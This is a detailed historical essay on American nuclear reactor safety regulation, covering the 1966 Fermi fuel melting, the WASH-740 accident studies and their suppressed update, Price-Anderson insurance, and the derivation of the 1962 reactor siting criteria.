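The AEC raised Fermi's power limit in stages. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963, but the company could not run it above 1 MWt until it received a high-power license in December 1965. Even then, the limit with the first set of fuel was 200 MWt, less than half the design maximum. Within that limit, the operators planned to pause for tests at about 10 percent and later 50 percent of power, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

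Low power limits what an accident can release. At a steady 1 MWt, the core holds some 27,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with about 11 million at 430 MWt. (These figures use the NRC's ratio for water-cooled reactors, but a fast reactor produces roughly similar amounts.) Engineers can therefore look for faults at low power, when a mistake would do comparatively little harm, although some faults appear only when the reactor is hot.

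On October 5, 1966, as the operators slowly raised the Fermi reactor's power, they noticed that the control rods were farther out than they should have been for 31 MWt and that several fuel assemblies were unusually hot. Instruments then detected fission products. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (Tashimo, 1970) describes an orderly shutdown. Two assemblies had partly melted. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports no abnormal releases.

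A zirconium plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that the two assemblies lost about 97 percent of their sodium flow, and that nearly 40 percent of one and about 25 percent of the other were damaged. It gives the reactor's power as 50 percent, which would be 100 MWt with this fuel. Tashimo's figure of 31 MWt is more plausible because it comes from a technical account of the event and fits a reactor whose power was still rising.

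The designers had added the zirconium to protect the vessel if the core ever melted. The failure came from a loose piece of it, though experts had spent years on the reactor's response to heat and the strength of its containment. Brooks had warned about this kind of detail in 1956.

The accident supports starting a reactor in steps, since it happened at about 7 percent of the design power and the operators had time to react. But even with a cautious start, people may still misunderstand the warning signs. Some assemblies had run hot in earlier tests, and the operators had shut down the reactor and moved fuel around the core to even out the temperatures, but had not found the plate.

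The Power Reactor Development Company abandoned the project in November 1972 because it could not pay for a new core, according to its *Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1975). In 1974, Douglas recalled the accident and repeated his warning about momentum in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, which concerned a small research reactor at Columbia University in Manhattan.

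### Ten megawatts

Congress had left research reactors such as Columbia's out of the 1957 requirements. Universities and companies use these reactors for teaching and experiments, and most are very small. The law required ACRS review and a public hearing only for power reactors and "testing" reactors, so someone had to define the difference between a research reactor and a testing reactor.

The regulators drew the line mainly by power. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations at the start of 2024, a reactor licensed for research and development counted as a testing facility if it ran above 10 MWt. It also counted if it ran above 1 MWt and had any of three features:

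- a loop through the core in which coolant circulates for experiments on fuel
- liquid fuel
- space for experiments in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches

Each feature makes a reactor's power a less reliable guide to its danger. A test loop may contain fuel that engineers expect to fail. Liquid fuel has no metal cladding to hold in its fission products. Inserting a large object into the core or removing one can quickly change the rate of fission.

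A testing reactor needs an ACRS review before construction and again before operation, and a mandatory hearing on its construction permit. For a research reactor, the NRC's staff still review safety at both steps, but an ACRS review isn't required, and the NRC holds a hearing only if someone with a stake in the outcome requests one. The University of Missouri runs its reactor at exactly 10 MWt and has a research license. The 20 MWt reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in Maryland, is a testing facility. In September 2024 the NRC approved construction of a liquid-fueled reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas, with a planned power of exactly 1 MWt.

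Changes since 2024 have made the distinction between research and testing reactors matter more. In December 2024, the NRC published a rule that removed the expiry dates from most research reactor licenses, while testing reactors still have to renew theirs. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the ACRS's staff and work to the minimum that the law requires. Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, the committee must still review power and testing reactors, but the order put more pressure on its optional reviews, including those of research reactors.

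## WASH-740 and its unpublished update, 1957–1965

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also strengthened the ACRS, was mainly about who would pay for a serious reactor accident, while the dispute over Fermi was mostly about whether one could happen. While Congress was considering the act, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how much harm a large reactor could do if nearly every protection failed. The AEC answered in March 1957 with a study usually called WASH-740, after its document number. In 1964 and 1965, the AEC had scientists repeat the work for larger reactors. The estimated harm was much greater, and the agency kept the results from the public.

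### An accident too large to insure

Insurers normally set their prices from past losses, but they had no record of large reactor accidents. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, American insurance companies formed pools in 1956 that could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million. The nuclear companies still wanted more cover. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago without a government guarantee. Consolidated Edison planned to build its reactor near New York but not to fuel it.

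Nobody knew how much more insurance was needed. In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, who had run an insurance agency before entering politics, asked the AEC for a full estimate of the damage a runaway reactor might cause. Representative Chet Holifield also worried that government insurance might encourage companies to build reactors closer to cities.

The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where the engineer Kenneth Downes led the project. Two AEC officials, Harold Price and Frank Pittman, admitted beforehand that on many points the researchers could do "little more than make intelligent guesses".

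### The hypothetical plant

WASH-740 assumed a plant of 500 MWt, which it equated with 100 to 200 MWe, beside a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. The plant had a pressure-resistant containment, and its boundary was 2,000 feet from the reactor. Under the 1948 formula, an uncontained reactor of that power would have needed seven miles of empty land in every direction. The hypothetical accident occurred after 180 days of operation, long enough for iodine-131 and other short-lived fission products to reach their maximum levels. By the NRC's later ratio, the core would have held about 13 million curies of iodine-131.

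The researchers first assumed how much radioactive material escaped. They then calculated how the weather would spread it, how many people would receive a harmful dose and how much property would be lost. They considered dry and rainy weather, by day and by night. They also tried two mixtures of particle sizes, because coarse dust settles sooner than fine dust. They repeated the work for three releases:

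| What escapes | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything leaves the core, but nothing leaves the containment | None likely | None likely | Cost of evacuation and of closing land nearby |
| All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | $0 to $205,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to $7 billion |

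The $205,000 figure comes from Mazuzan and Walker's history. It may be an error, because it looks far too small for an accident that injured up to 13,000 people. Even if the containment held, people living nearby might have to leave, presumably because of gamma rays from the trapped gases.

The largest release was the one Teller's committee had assumed in 1948. For that release, the estimates ranged from no deaths to 3,400. The reactor and site were also the same in every estimate, so the difference came entirely from the weather and the dust.

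WASH-740, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, set no upper limit on the damage an accident could cause. It warned that some kinds of weather, combined with other very bad conditions, could cause more damage than its highest figures. Many people later took those figures as a ceiling, and the official catalog summary of the report describes "the worst possible reactor accidents".

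They also asked reactor experts for the odds. Some thought that nobody could calculate such a thing, and others feared that a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few experts gave rough figures for each reactor in each year:

- serious damage to the core, with nothing escaping from the reactor vessel: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000
- a large release from the vessel that stayed inside the containment: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000
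- a major release outside the containment: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion

WASH-740 said that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Much of the reassurance they offered depended on the containment. The last two lines, compared high figure with high and low with low, suggest that the experts expected it to fail between once in 100 such accidents and once in 100,000.

WASH-740 used its most pessimistic odds to calculate the risk to an ordinary American. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 3,000 people, the average toll would be three deaths a year. Each person would then have about a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year, compared with 1 in 5,000 for a car accident.

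### What Congress did with the figures

The study had little effect on the Price-Anderson Act. According to the NRC's *Dilemma over Disasters*, a chapter of Walker's *Containing the Atom*, the bill passed with little debate. Its main terms were already about a year old.

In 1956 the AEC had proposed unlimited government cover because it saw no sound basis for choosing a limit. Anderson wanted a ceiling that budget-conscious colleagues would accept. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Private insurers' $60 million brought the total to $560 million, about a twelfth of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. If an accident cost more, the victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. The Brookhaven figures supported the AEC's original proposal, but by then the agency had accepted Anderson's ceiling.

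A reactor's size affected how much private insurance its owner had to buy. In 1956 the AEC's staff considered basing the amount on power, fission products and the surrounding area, but rejected such formulas as arbitrary. Congress nevertheless set a threshold in Section 170 of the amended Atomic Energy Act, which required the owner of any power plant of 100 MWe or more to carry the maximum that private insurers offered. The AEC could accept less for a smaller reactor, depending on its type, size and location.

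The AEC then wrote its own formula for many of the smaller reactors and put it in the Code of Federal Regulations. The owner multiplied a fixed sum per thermal kilowatt by a population factor between 1 and 2. To find the factor, the owner drew a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of its power in thermal megawatts, then divided the population of each district in the circle by the square of its distance and added the results. For a 100 MWt reactor, the radius was ten miles, and a town of 40,000 people added 1,600 to the total if it was five miles away or 400 if it was ten.

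Private insurers also considered a reactor's size and location, as well as its type, use and containment. In 1957 they quoted $130,000 a year for the Yankee plant in rural Massachusetts and $250,000 for Dresden. If Yankee's premium bought the full $60 million of cover, the insurers would have broken even with one total loss about every 460 years. This rate was not their estimate of the odds, because the premium also had to cover smaller claims and expenses, and they promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed low. But if they had been confident that the odds of a total loss were one in a million a year, they would have expected such losses to average only $60 a year. They charged far more because they had little experience to go on.

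### Larger reactors and no credit for safeguards

The government's cover applied only to plants that the AEC licensed before August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before requesting an extension. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, said it would.

Brookhaven took on the work in July 1964 and again put Downes in charge. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led a steering committee of officials. Some of them expected less alarming results this time, since engineers had learned much about reactors and improved the safeguards. But plants had also grown. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was to produce 515 MWe, and Downes's team based its worst case on a 1,000 MWe plant.

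The Brookhaven scientists declined to estimate probabilities because they had neither the expertise nor reliable data. They also assumed no benefit from engineered safeguards. Downes looked for the most pessimistic accident "that cannot be shown false". At a meeting on December 16, 1964, he described one in which the core melted and fell to the bottom of its vessel, the safeguards failed and a large hole opened in the containment. Radioactive material could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The scientists expected the upper limit of the consequences to be 40 to 100 times the 1957 estimate.

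Reactor size can explain only part of the worse results, although *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) attributes them simply to the larger reactors and their additional fission products. A 1,000 MWe plant makes about 3,000 MWt, six times the heat of the 1957 plant, so it holds about six times as much iodine-131. Changes in other assumptions, such as how long the reactor had run or how the material spread, probably account for much of the rest. The surviving figures are also hard to reconcile. One working estimate of 45,000 deaths was 13 times the 1957 maximum, but a later draft put the damage at $17 billion, less than two and a half times the 1957 figure.

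AEC officials complained that a new study would be pointless if it ignored both the odds of an accident and the newer safeguards. Downes replied that no radioactive material would reach the public if the containment worked, but that it could conceivably fail. He said he knew of no experiments showing that the consequences would be much smaller. David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the steering committee, accused his colleagues of secretly hoping that "some other group will supply optimistic probabilities".

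The insurance law made the problem worse. If Brookhaven assumed that the containment worked, the damage outside the plant would be so small that the industry would hardly need government cover, but assuming that it failed would give opponents of nuclear power a frightening number to quote. The AEC was especially worried about the coal industry, which was campaigning against subsidies for its new competitor. Beck suggested dividing the work into a short summary without damage figures and, some months later, a technical report that did not mention insurance.

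### An upper bound of 1 in 500

Beck also hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Its analysts looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American experience with various reactor types and were 95 percent confident that the chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

Some accounts turn this into a prediction of one major accident every 500 years of operation, but it was an upper bound. If accidents happen at random at a rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years is

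e^(−1500r)

The chance of 1,500 reactor-years without an accident falls to 5 percent when the accident rate, *r*, is about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500 per reactor-year. An accident-free record of that length made a higher rate unlikely, but it was also consistent with a rate of one in a million. The analysts thought the true rate was lower than 1 in 500 but did not have the data to show it. Wellock points out that at 1 in 500, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year.

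A second estimate, based on expert judgment, some failure data and diagrams of reactor systems, put the odds of an accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion for each year a reactor ran. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

In his own draft, Beck wrote that the experts thought the chance might be as low as one in a billion. But he noted that there had been hundreds of minor incidents at nuclear plants in seven years, and that some of the cracks and corrosion in vessels, pipes and valves could have led to serious accidents.

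### The two-page letter

By late January 1965, Brookhaven had written a summary that gave no damage figures and stated only that the damage could "conceivably" be "substantially greater" than estimated in 1957. The scientists planned to publish their figures later in a separate document, in which they estimated that an accident could contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometers.

Beck showed the drafts to a safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that companies should build no more reactors. Downes said they did not, but that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". Vann later questioned whether a report based on such unrealistic assumptions would serve any purpose. He recommended that outside experts reassess the drafts and that Congress receive only a brief statement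 in the meantime.

The commissioners first heard about the problem in March, and most of them liked Vann's suggestion. John Palfrey, a law professor who had joined the AEC in 1962, objected. The agency was considering reactors in cities while insisting that the industry still needed government insurance. Palfrey told his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to take, and that hiding the report would make the AEC look even worse.

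Palfrey's comparison was a little unfair to the companies. A utility could reasonably refuse a tiny chance of bankruptcy even if the country could accept the same risk. But insurance could only compensate people near the plant for their injuries, not prevent them.

On June 18, 1965, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter that included none of Brookhaven's figures. He wrote that major accidents were now less likely but could have greater consequences, and that both points strengthened the case for insurance. Congress extended the law for another ten years.

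The AEC then tried to hide the study's existence. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to write about it. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a proposed California plant, asked for a copy, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In *The Nation* that October, Pesonen accused the AEC of abandoning or suppressing the study.

The NRC history concludes that scientists lost little when the AEC withheld the update, because it contained no major new method or finding about reactor safety. It also judges the decision unwise, since too many people in the industry already knew about the work. The AEC had let the industry see a safety document that it refused to give the public, as it had with the ACRS's letter on Fermi.

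### Where the 45,000 deaths come from

The AEC released the papers in 1973. Wellock reports that Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, had threatened to sue. The antinuclear group WISE attributes the release to a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The AEC never issued an update to WASH-740, and its scientists did not finish one. But WISE also presents 45,000 deaths as a finding of a study that Brookhaven completed in 1965. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* attributes the same number, along with 100,000 injuries, to "an updated 1965 issue" of the report.

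The estimate of 45,000 deaths is genuine, but it comes from internal papers and not from a finished study. It was a working figure from the team's 1964 discussions with the AEC's steering committee, based on Downes's worst-case assumptions for a large modern reactor. The team soon decided to leave all deaths and injuries out of both the summary and the separate damage estimates, because it thought the figures were too uncertain to publish and were sure to cause strong reactions.

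### Making rules without odds

Vann's objection also applied to the 1957 study. A worst case is a poor basis for a rule if nobody knows how likely it is. An airliner could crash into a full stadium, but governments don't ban flights over cities for that reason. A regulator who considered only the worst case might have to forbid large dams and chemical plants as well as reactors.

The expected number of deaths in the 1957 study depended heavily on the assumed odds of a major accident. The most pessimistic odds gave an average of about three deaths a year from 100 reactors, while the most optimistic, one in a billion, gave about one death every 3,000 years. Congress might reasonably have wanted different rules in those two situations, but WASH-740 could not establish which estimate was closer to the truth.

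But the AEC was already licensing reactors without knowing how likely the worst accident was. Dismissing that accident as too unlikely also required a probability, and the AEC's contractor had produced figures ranging from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The size of the possible harm was also uncertain, but much less so.

Estimates of harm can justify some rules even without an estimate of how likely an accident is. Regulators can reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety from the owner of a larger reactor, or of one with more people downwind. Brookhaven's cases also showed that almost all the harm to the public depended on whether the containment held, which was a good reason to test the containment and the equipment that protected it. A government deciding how much money to set aside for victims mainly needs to know how large the loss could be.

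A worst-case estimate cannot determine how much evidence is enough or exactly where to set a limit. Congress chose round numbers, $500 million and 100 MWe. The maximum credible accident that the AEC used in reviewing plants was not based on calculated odds either.

### Later estimates

WASH-740 remained a problem for the AEC long after 1965. Time magazine wrote that the report's figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. In 1972 the agency hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to direct a new study, which one senior AEC official hoped would "bury WASH-740". The study would estimate both the odds and the consequences of a reactor accident.

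Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a possible failure back to the parts that could cause it. If a plant has two emergency pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000. But a fire or a loss of electricity could stop both pumps at once, so the analysts also had to look for common causes.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people and about $4 million. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. According to Wellock, the draft study the next year put the overall chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times what many experts had assumed. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause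 failures, whereas reviewers had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe. A stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The estimated consequences, however, were smaller than in earlier studies, which the NRC wrote had "deliberately maximized" them. The NRC also concluded that other disasters, such as fires, dam failures and earthquakes, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. Critics attacked this comparison because the record of past plane crashes was much more reliable than Rasmussen's calculated odds. The NRC's charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. The agency withdrew part of its support for the study in 1979.

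WASH-1400 estimated accident probabilities but did not set a limit on risk. The NRC stated that it had not judged what risk was acceptable and that a broader part of society should decide. The agency now calls probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of WASH-1400, "one of our most powerful tools".

The results can still change a great deal when analysts revise their assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists compares two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but later revised that to twice as likely.

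Later studies of accident consequences also produced very different results. Sandia National Laboratories calculated the effects of a severe accident at each American plant site, and Congress published the results in November 1982. The highest estimates for some sites were tens of thousands of early deaths. NIRS, another antinuclear group, cautions that even these "peak" results were not necessarily the worst possible.

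In 2012 the NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, a detailed study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. The study used better computer models of core melting and the movement of fission products through a plant. It found that accidents would develop more slowly and release less material than the 1982 study had assumed, which would give most people time to leave. It predicted essentially no early deaths, even if operators failed to stop the core from melting. But it covered a small set of accidents at two plants and assumed that nearly everyone nearby would evacuate. It also reported individual cancer risk instead of total deaths, so its results are hard to compare directly with the 3,400 deaths estimated in 1957 or the 45,000 estimated in 1964.

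## The siting criteria of 1962

No practical site could have protected a reactor's neighbors from the worst accident in WASH-740. To license any reactors, the AEC had to plan for a milder accident. Through most of the 1950s, it settled the details separately for each plant. Two small projects, at Elk River in Minnesota and Jamestown in New York, pushed it toward a written standard.

### Elk River and Jamestown

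In 1958 the ACRS reviewed a 58 MWt boiling-water reactor that the Rural Cooperative Power Association planned to build near the small town of Elk River. The association's engineers assumed that the whole core melted and released all of its radioactive iodine into the containment, which then leaked at its design rate. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the engineers calculated that a person standing downwind at the edge of the exclusion area for eight hours would receive a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem.

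The AEC's staff and the ACRS worried that accepting this figure "may imply approval of a standard which is much too high". They recommended the site anyway, after considering design changes and research that might bring the actual dose below the estimate. The containment had to meet its specified leak rate, and the association had to acquire some state-owned land to enlarge the exclusion area. The committee admitted that it was relaxing its earlier practice on distance.

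In October the commissioners asked the ACRS to compare Elk River with three reactors it had already approved. The members found they had no agreed answers to some basic questions. In one version of the accident, 25 people would receive the 4,800 rem, and nobody could say whether that was acceptable. One member pointed out that the committee always assumed the accident would happen but had never analyzed its likelihood. In November Clifford Beck, then head of the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, told a subcommittee that he would be concerned if anyone received more than 25 rem to the whole body or 200 rem to the thyroid over eight hours. The Elk River estimate was 24 times that thyroid dose. The subcommittee's chairman wondered whether such a wide margin would mean "overprotection in this industry".

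Jamestown wanted a small pressurized-water reactor that the AEC would build and operate. City officials discussed the plan with the agency in the summer of 1959, but the staff later informally rejected the site before the city had made a formal proposal. The officials complained that the AEC was applying requirements that had not existed when the talks began. Their congressman attended a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1960, where AEC chairman John McCone promised that written requirements would come soon.

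### The 1959 draft

An earlier attempt to set siting criteria, in 1959, had failed. Early that year Beck drew up a list of factors for judging sites. When a physicist on the ACRS suggested a numerical method instead, a colleague replied that such a calculation would not be feasible within his lifetime. The AEC published Beck's list for comment in May. The list set a minimum exclusion distance of a quarter of a mile for any reactor and half to three-quarters of a mile for large ones. The suggested distance from the nearest town was several miles, and for large reactors the suggested distance from large cities was 10 to 20 miles.

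Beck informally drew the line between small and large at 100 MWt. At a meeting of the Atomic Industrial Forum in June, Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison complained about the vague wording. "Is Dresden a large power reactor?" he asked, referring to his company's plant near Chicago. He thought it was, but that it would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison worried instead that firm numbers would tie companies to "figures which may quickly become outdated". Both objections were reasonable. Within five years a utility was planning a 515 MWe plant at Oyster Creek, and a rule that classed it with a 110 MWt plant would have been of little use.

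A single cutoff also gives owners an incentive to apply for a power level just below it. Under Beck's figures, the required distance would at least double once a reactor passed 100 MWt. An owner planning 110 MWt could have saved a good deal of land by applying for 99 MWt instead, although the danger to the neighbors would hardly have changed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FOIA/PA-2002-0171* (2002), an index of the AEC's files on the rule, lists letters from utilities, manufacturers and state health departments. It also shows that the AEC extended the comment deadline to late August. Most of the responses were negative. The AEC concluded that the industry wanted guidance but not firm rules, and withdrew the proposal.

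### The committee's objection to numbers

Beck tried again in 1960, this time using a calculation that gave three "benchmark" distances for a reactor of any power instead of dividing reactors into two sizes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) accepted most of his technical assumptions but did not want them in a regulation. In an October letter to McCone, *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), the committee explained that no experiment could yet confirm the right numbers, so publishing them would create "a false sense of positiveness". The members also expected official numbers to discourage applicants from suggesting better ones, and to make owners less alert to problems at a site that the AEC had already approved.

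The committee used numbers in its own reviews. It compared each application with a "generalized accident" that assumed nearly the same release as Beck's, and it called the reasoning behind that release "admittedly loose". It was also considering a limit of 4 million man-rem, equivalent to 4 rem each for a million people, on the total dose to everyone who received between 1 and 25 rem. Under a limit on individual doses alone, 20 rem to each of 50,000 townspeople is as acceptable as 20 rem to one farmer.

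In December, after a commissioner asked for something the public could use, the committee's chairman sent a shorter list. Silverman (1960), in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, called for at least three independent barriers in most reactors and offered some example values, while warning that their validity was open to question. Under one of them, cities should be far enough away that no inhabitant would receive more than 300 rem even if every barrier failed completely and most of the fission products escaped.

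Beck replied to the committee's objections when he met the commissioners that month. He admitted that his distances were partly arbitrary, but he preferred a published procedure to an undefined one. He also thought numbers would encourage research, because companies would try to "beat the system" by showing that the real values for their plants were better than the official ones. Jamestown's experience supports Beck's preference for a published procedure, because the city could not have known whether its site would pass and could not challenge the reasoning when it failed.

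The two sides settled in early 1961 by calling the document a guide instead of a rule. They also softened its language, changing "evacuation area" to "low population zone" and dropping the phrase "maximum credible accident" while keeping the release it stood for. The AEC published this version for comment on February 11, with a sample calculation in an appendix.

Most of the industry disliked the appendix. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961) includes a warning from Japanese nuclear companies that the figures would become fixed in the minds of the public and the authorities, whatever the AEC called them. But the Los Angeles water and power department asked for more figures, and Consolidated Edison proposed a graph that would lower the allowed dose as the number of people at risk rose.

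The Atomic Industrial Forum rewrote the whole document to give more weight to engineered safeguards. The AEC's staff copied entire sections of the Forum's version into the final text and moved the sample calculation to a separate technical paper. The staff kept the population center distance, which the Forum had wanted to delete because the figure behind it had no technical basis.

### Part 100 as adopted

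The AEC published the final criteria in the Federal Register on April 12, 1962, and they took effect 30 days later as Part 100 of its regulations. (Mazuzan and Walker date publication to June 1, but the Federal Register is the official record.) Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), the applicant had to assume a large release from the core and then work out three distances:

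- The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- The low population zone had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge would stay within the same limits during the entire passage of the radioactive cloud. It could have residents, but few enough that the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter them in time.
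- The population center distance, measured to the nearest edge of a town of more than about 25,000 people, had to be at least one and one-third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone. Very large cities might need to be farther away.

The criteria contained no figure in megawatts. The required distance rose smoothly with power, so nobody had to define "large".

The AEC called the document an "interim guide" because there was too little experience for detailed standards. It encouraged applicants to show that other considerations mattered, and it could accept a poor site if the reactor had suitable safeguards. For new and unproven designs, the protection had to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". The ACRS had taken the stricter position in its October letter that novel reactors belonged at isolated sites. The final text allowed "either site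 isolation or engineered features", so the owner of an untested reactor could offer safeguards that might also be new.

The whole-body limit of 25 rem came from the emergency dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime without its counting against their record. No radiation-protection body had endorsed the thyroid limit of 300 rem, which Mazuzan and Walker call completely arbitrary. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for 150 rem, because radiation-protection bodies allowed workers six times as much radiation to the thyroid as to the whole body. The AEC stressed that neither 25 nor 300 rem was an acceptable emergency dose for the public, and that both were only reference values for comparing sites.

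### The maximum credible accident

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (1962), a separate technical paper by DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues at the AEC, is usually known by its number, TID-14844. It defines the maximum credible accident as one whose potential hazard would not be exceeded by that of any other accident considered credible during the plant's lifetime.

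The accident chosen for a water-cooled reactor was the complete break of a major pipe, after which the fuel melts and some of the fission products reach the air inside the containment. Such a break was considered extremely unlikely. Even if it happened, the fuel would melt only if the emergency sprays or flooding systems failed or could not keep up.

The AEC's regulators used this accident to escape a dilemma that Mazuzan and Walker describe. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited them to sites hundreds of miles from a city, while assuming that all the safeguards worked would have let them approve any site. They compromised by relying on the containment to stay intact while assuming that the fuel and the cooling system failed completely.

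Several commenters in 1961 doubted that anyone could identify the maximum credible accident. A University of Michigan law project suggested that, at least for test reactors, less serious but more likely accidents might matter more. WASH-1400's findings on small pipe breaks later supported this point for power reactors. Oak Ridge objected to the draft's stated aim that an accident beyond the credible one should not kill a "catastrophic" number of people. The AEC had defined neither the accident nor the number. The final version left out this aim.

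### From the core to the boundary

DiNunno and colleagues turned the accident into distances by following the iodine from the fuel to a person's thyroid. For the exclusion distance of the 630 MWt Dresden reactor, the steps are:

1. After a long period of operation, the core holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per thermal megawatt, or 15.8 million curies in all.
2. The accident releases all of the noble gases (xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (mainly iodine) and 1 percent of the solids into the containment. That puts 7.9 million curies of iodine-131 in the building.
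3. Half of this iodine sticks to walls and equipment, which leaves about 4 million curies in the air.
4. The containment leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day. In two hours, about one part in 12,000 gets out, or some 330 curies.
5. The wind blows steadily toward one person at one meter per second. Warm air lies above cooler air and keeps the cloud narrow and close to the ground. Most parts of the country have weather like this 15 to 25 percent of the time.
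6. The person breathes 10 cubic meters of air in eight hours, the rate for an adult at work.

The amount that the person inhales is

A = RQP / (πuσ₁σ₂)

where *A* is in curies, *R* is the breathing rate, *Q* is the number of curies that escape per megawatt, *P* is the reactor's power and *u* is the wind speed. The two σ terms measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and vertically. Each grows with distance to the power of 0.75, so their product grows with distance to the power of 1.5. Converting curies into dose and adding the other iodine isotopes gives, approximately,

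D = 11,000 P / d^1.5

with the thyroid dose *D* in rem, *P* in thermal megawatts and the distance *d* in meters. Setting *D* at 300 rem and *P* at 630 MWt gives

d = (11,000 × 630 / 300)^(2/3) ≈ 811 meters

or 0.50 mile. A person there would breathe in roughly a ten-thousandth of a curie of iodine-131. That would give the thyroid about 165 rem, and the shorter-lived iodine isotopes would supply the rest.

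For the low population zone, the calculation assumes that a person stays until the iodine has decayed and breathes at the 24-hour average rate. Some 45,000 curies of iodine-131 escape in that time instead of 330, and the distance grows to 7.4 miles. Adding a third, a fraction with no derivation, gives a population center distance of 9.9 miles. By the same equation, the added distance lowers the thyroid dose from 300 rem to about 195. The staff's 1960 draft, which Silverman and the ACRS had reviewed, gave 50 to 100 rem at the same relative distance.

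For reactors below about 300 MWt, gamma rays from the containment, rather than inhaled iodine, set the exclusion distance. Xenon, krypton and other fission products inside the containment give off these rays, and DiNunno and colleagues assumed no shielding by its walls. A person at the boundary would receive 25 rem from the gamma rays before receiving 300 rem from inhaled iodine. This explains why their calculated exclusion distance fell only from 0.31 mile at 300 MWt to 0.25 mile at 100 MWt.

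Where iodine sets the limit, the required distance grows with reactor power to the two-thirds, instead of with its square root as in the 1948 formula, so a tenfold increase in power requires 4.6 times the distance. The published table stopped at 1,500 MWt. Extending it to 3,000 MWt gives a low population zone of 21 miles and a population center distance of 28 miles. But DiNunno and colleagues estimated that sprays and filters, which the sample calculation ignored, might reduce the airborne iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A tenfold reduction would cut the 21 miles to 4.5. Owners of large reactors therefore had a strong reason to ask for credit for such equipment.

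### Three plants compared

DiNunno and colleagues compared their results with 15 proposed or already approved reactors. For three of them, the table also gives the result of the 1948 formula, which assumed no containment.

| | Dresden 1 | Indian Point 1 | Elk River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 630 MWt | 585 MWt | 58 MWt |
| Exclusion radius under the 1948 formula | 7.9 miles | 7.6 miles | 2.4 miles |
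| Exclusion distance calculated in 1962 | 0.50 mile | 0.48 mile | 0.22 mile |
| Actual exclusion distance | 0.50 mile | 0.30 mile | 0.23 mile |
| Population center distance calculated in 1962 | 9.9 miles | 9.4 miles | 2.0 miles |
| Actual population center distance | 14 miles | 17 miles | 20 miles |

Under the 1948 formula, Dresden's owner would have had to control almost 200 square miles. The 1962 calculation reduced that to less than one. The low population zone served some of the purpose of the old exclusion area, but people could live in it and the owner did not have to buy it.

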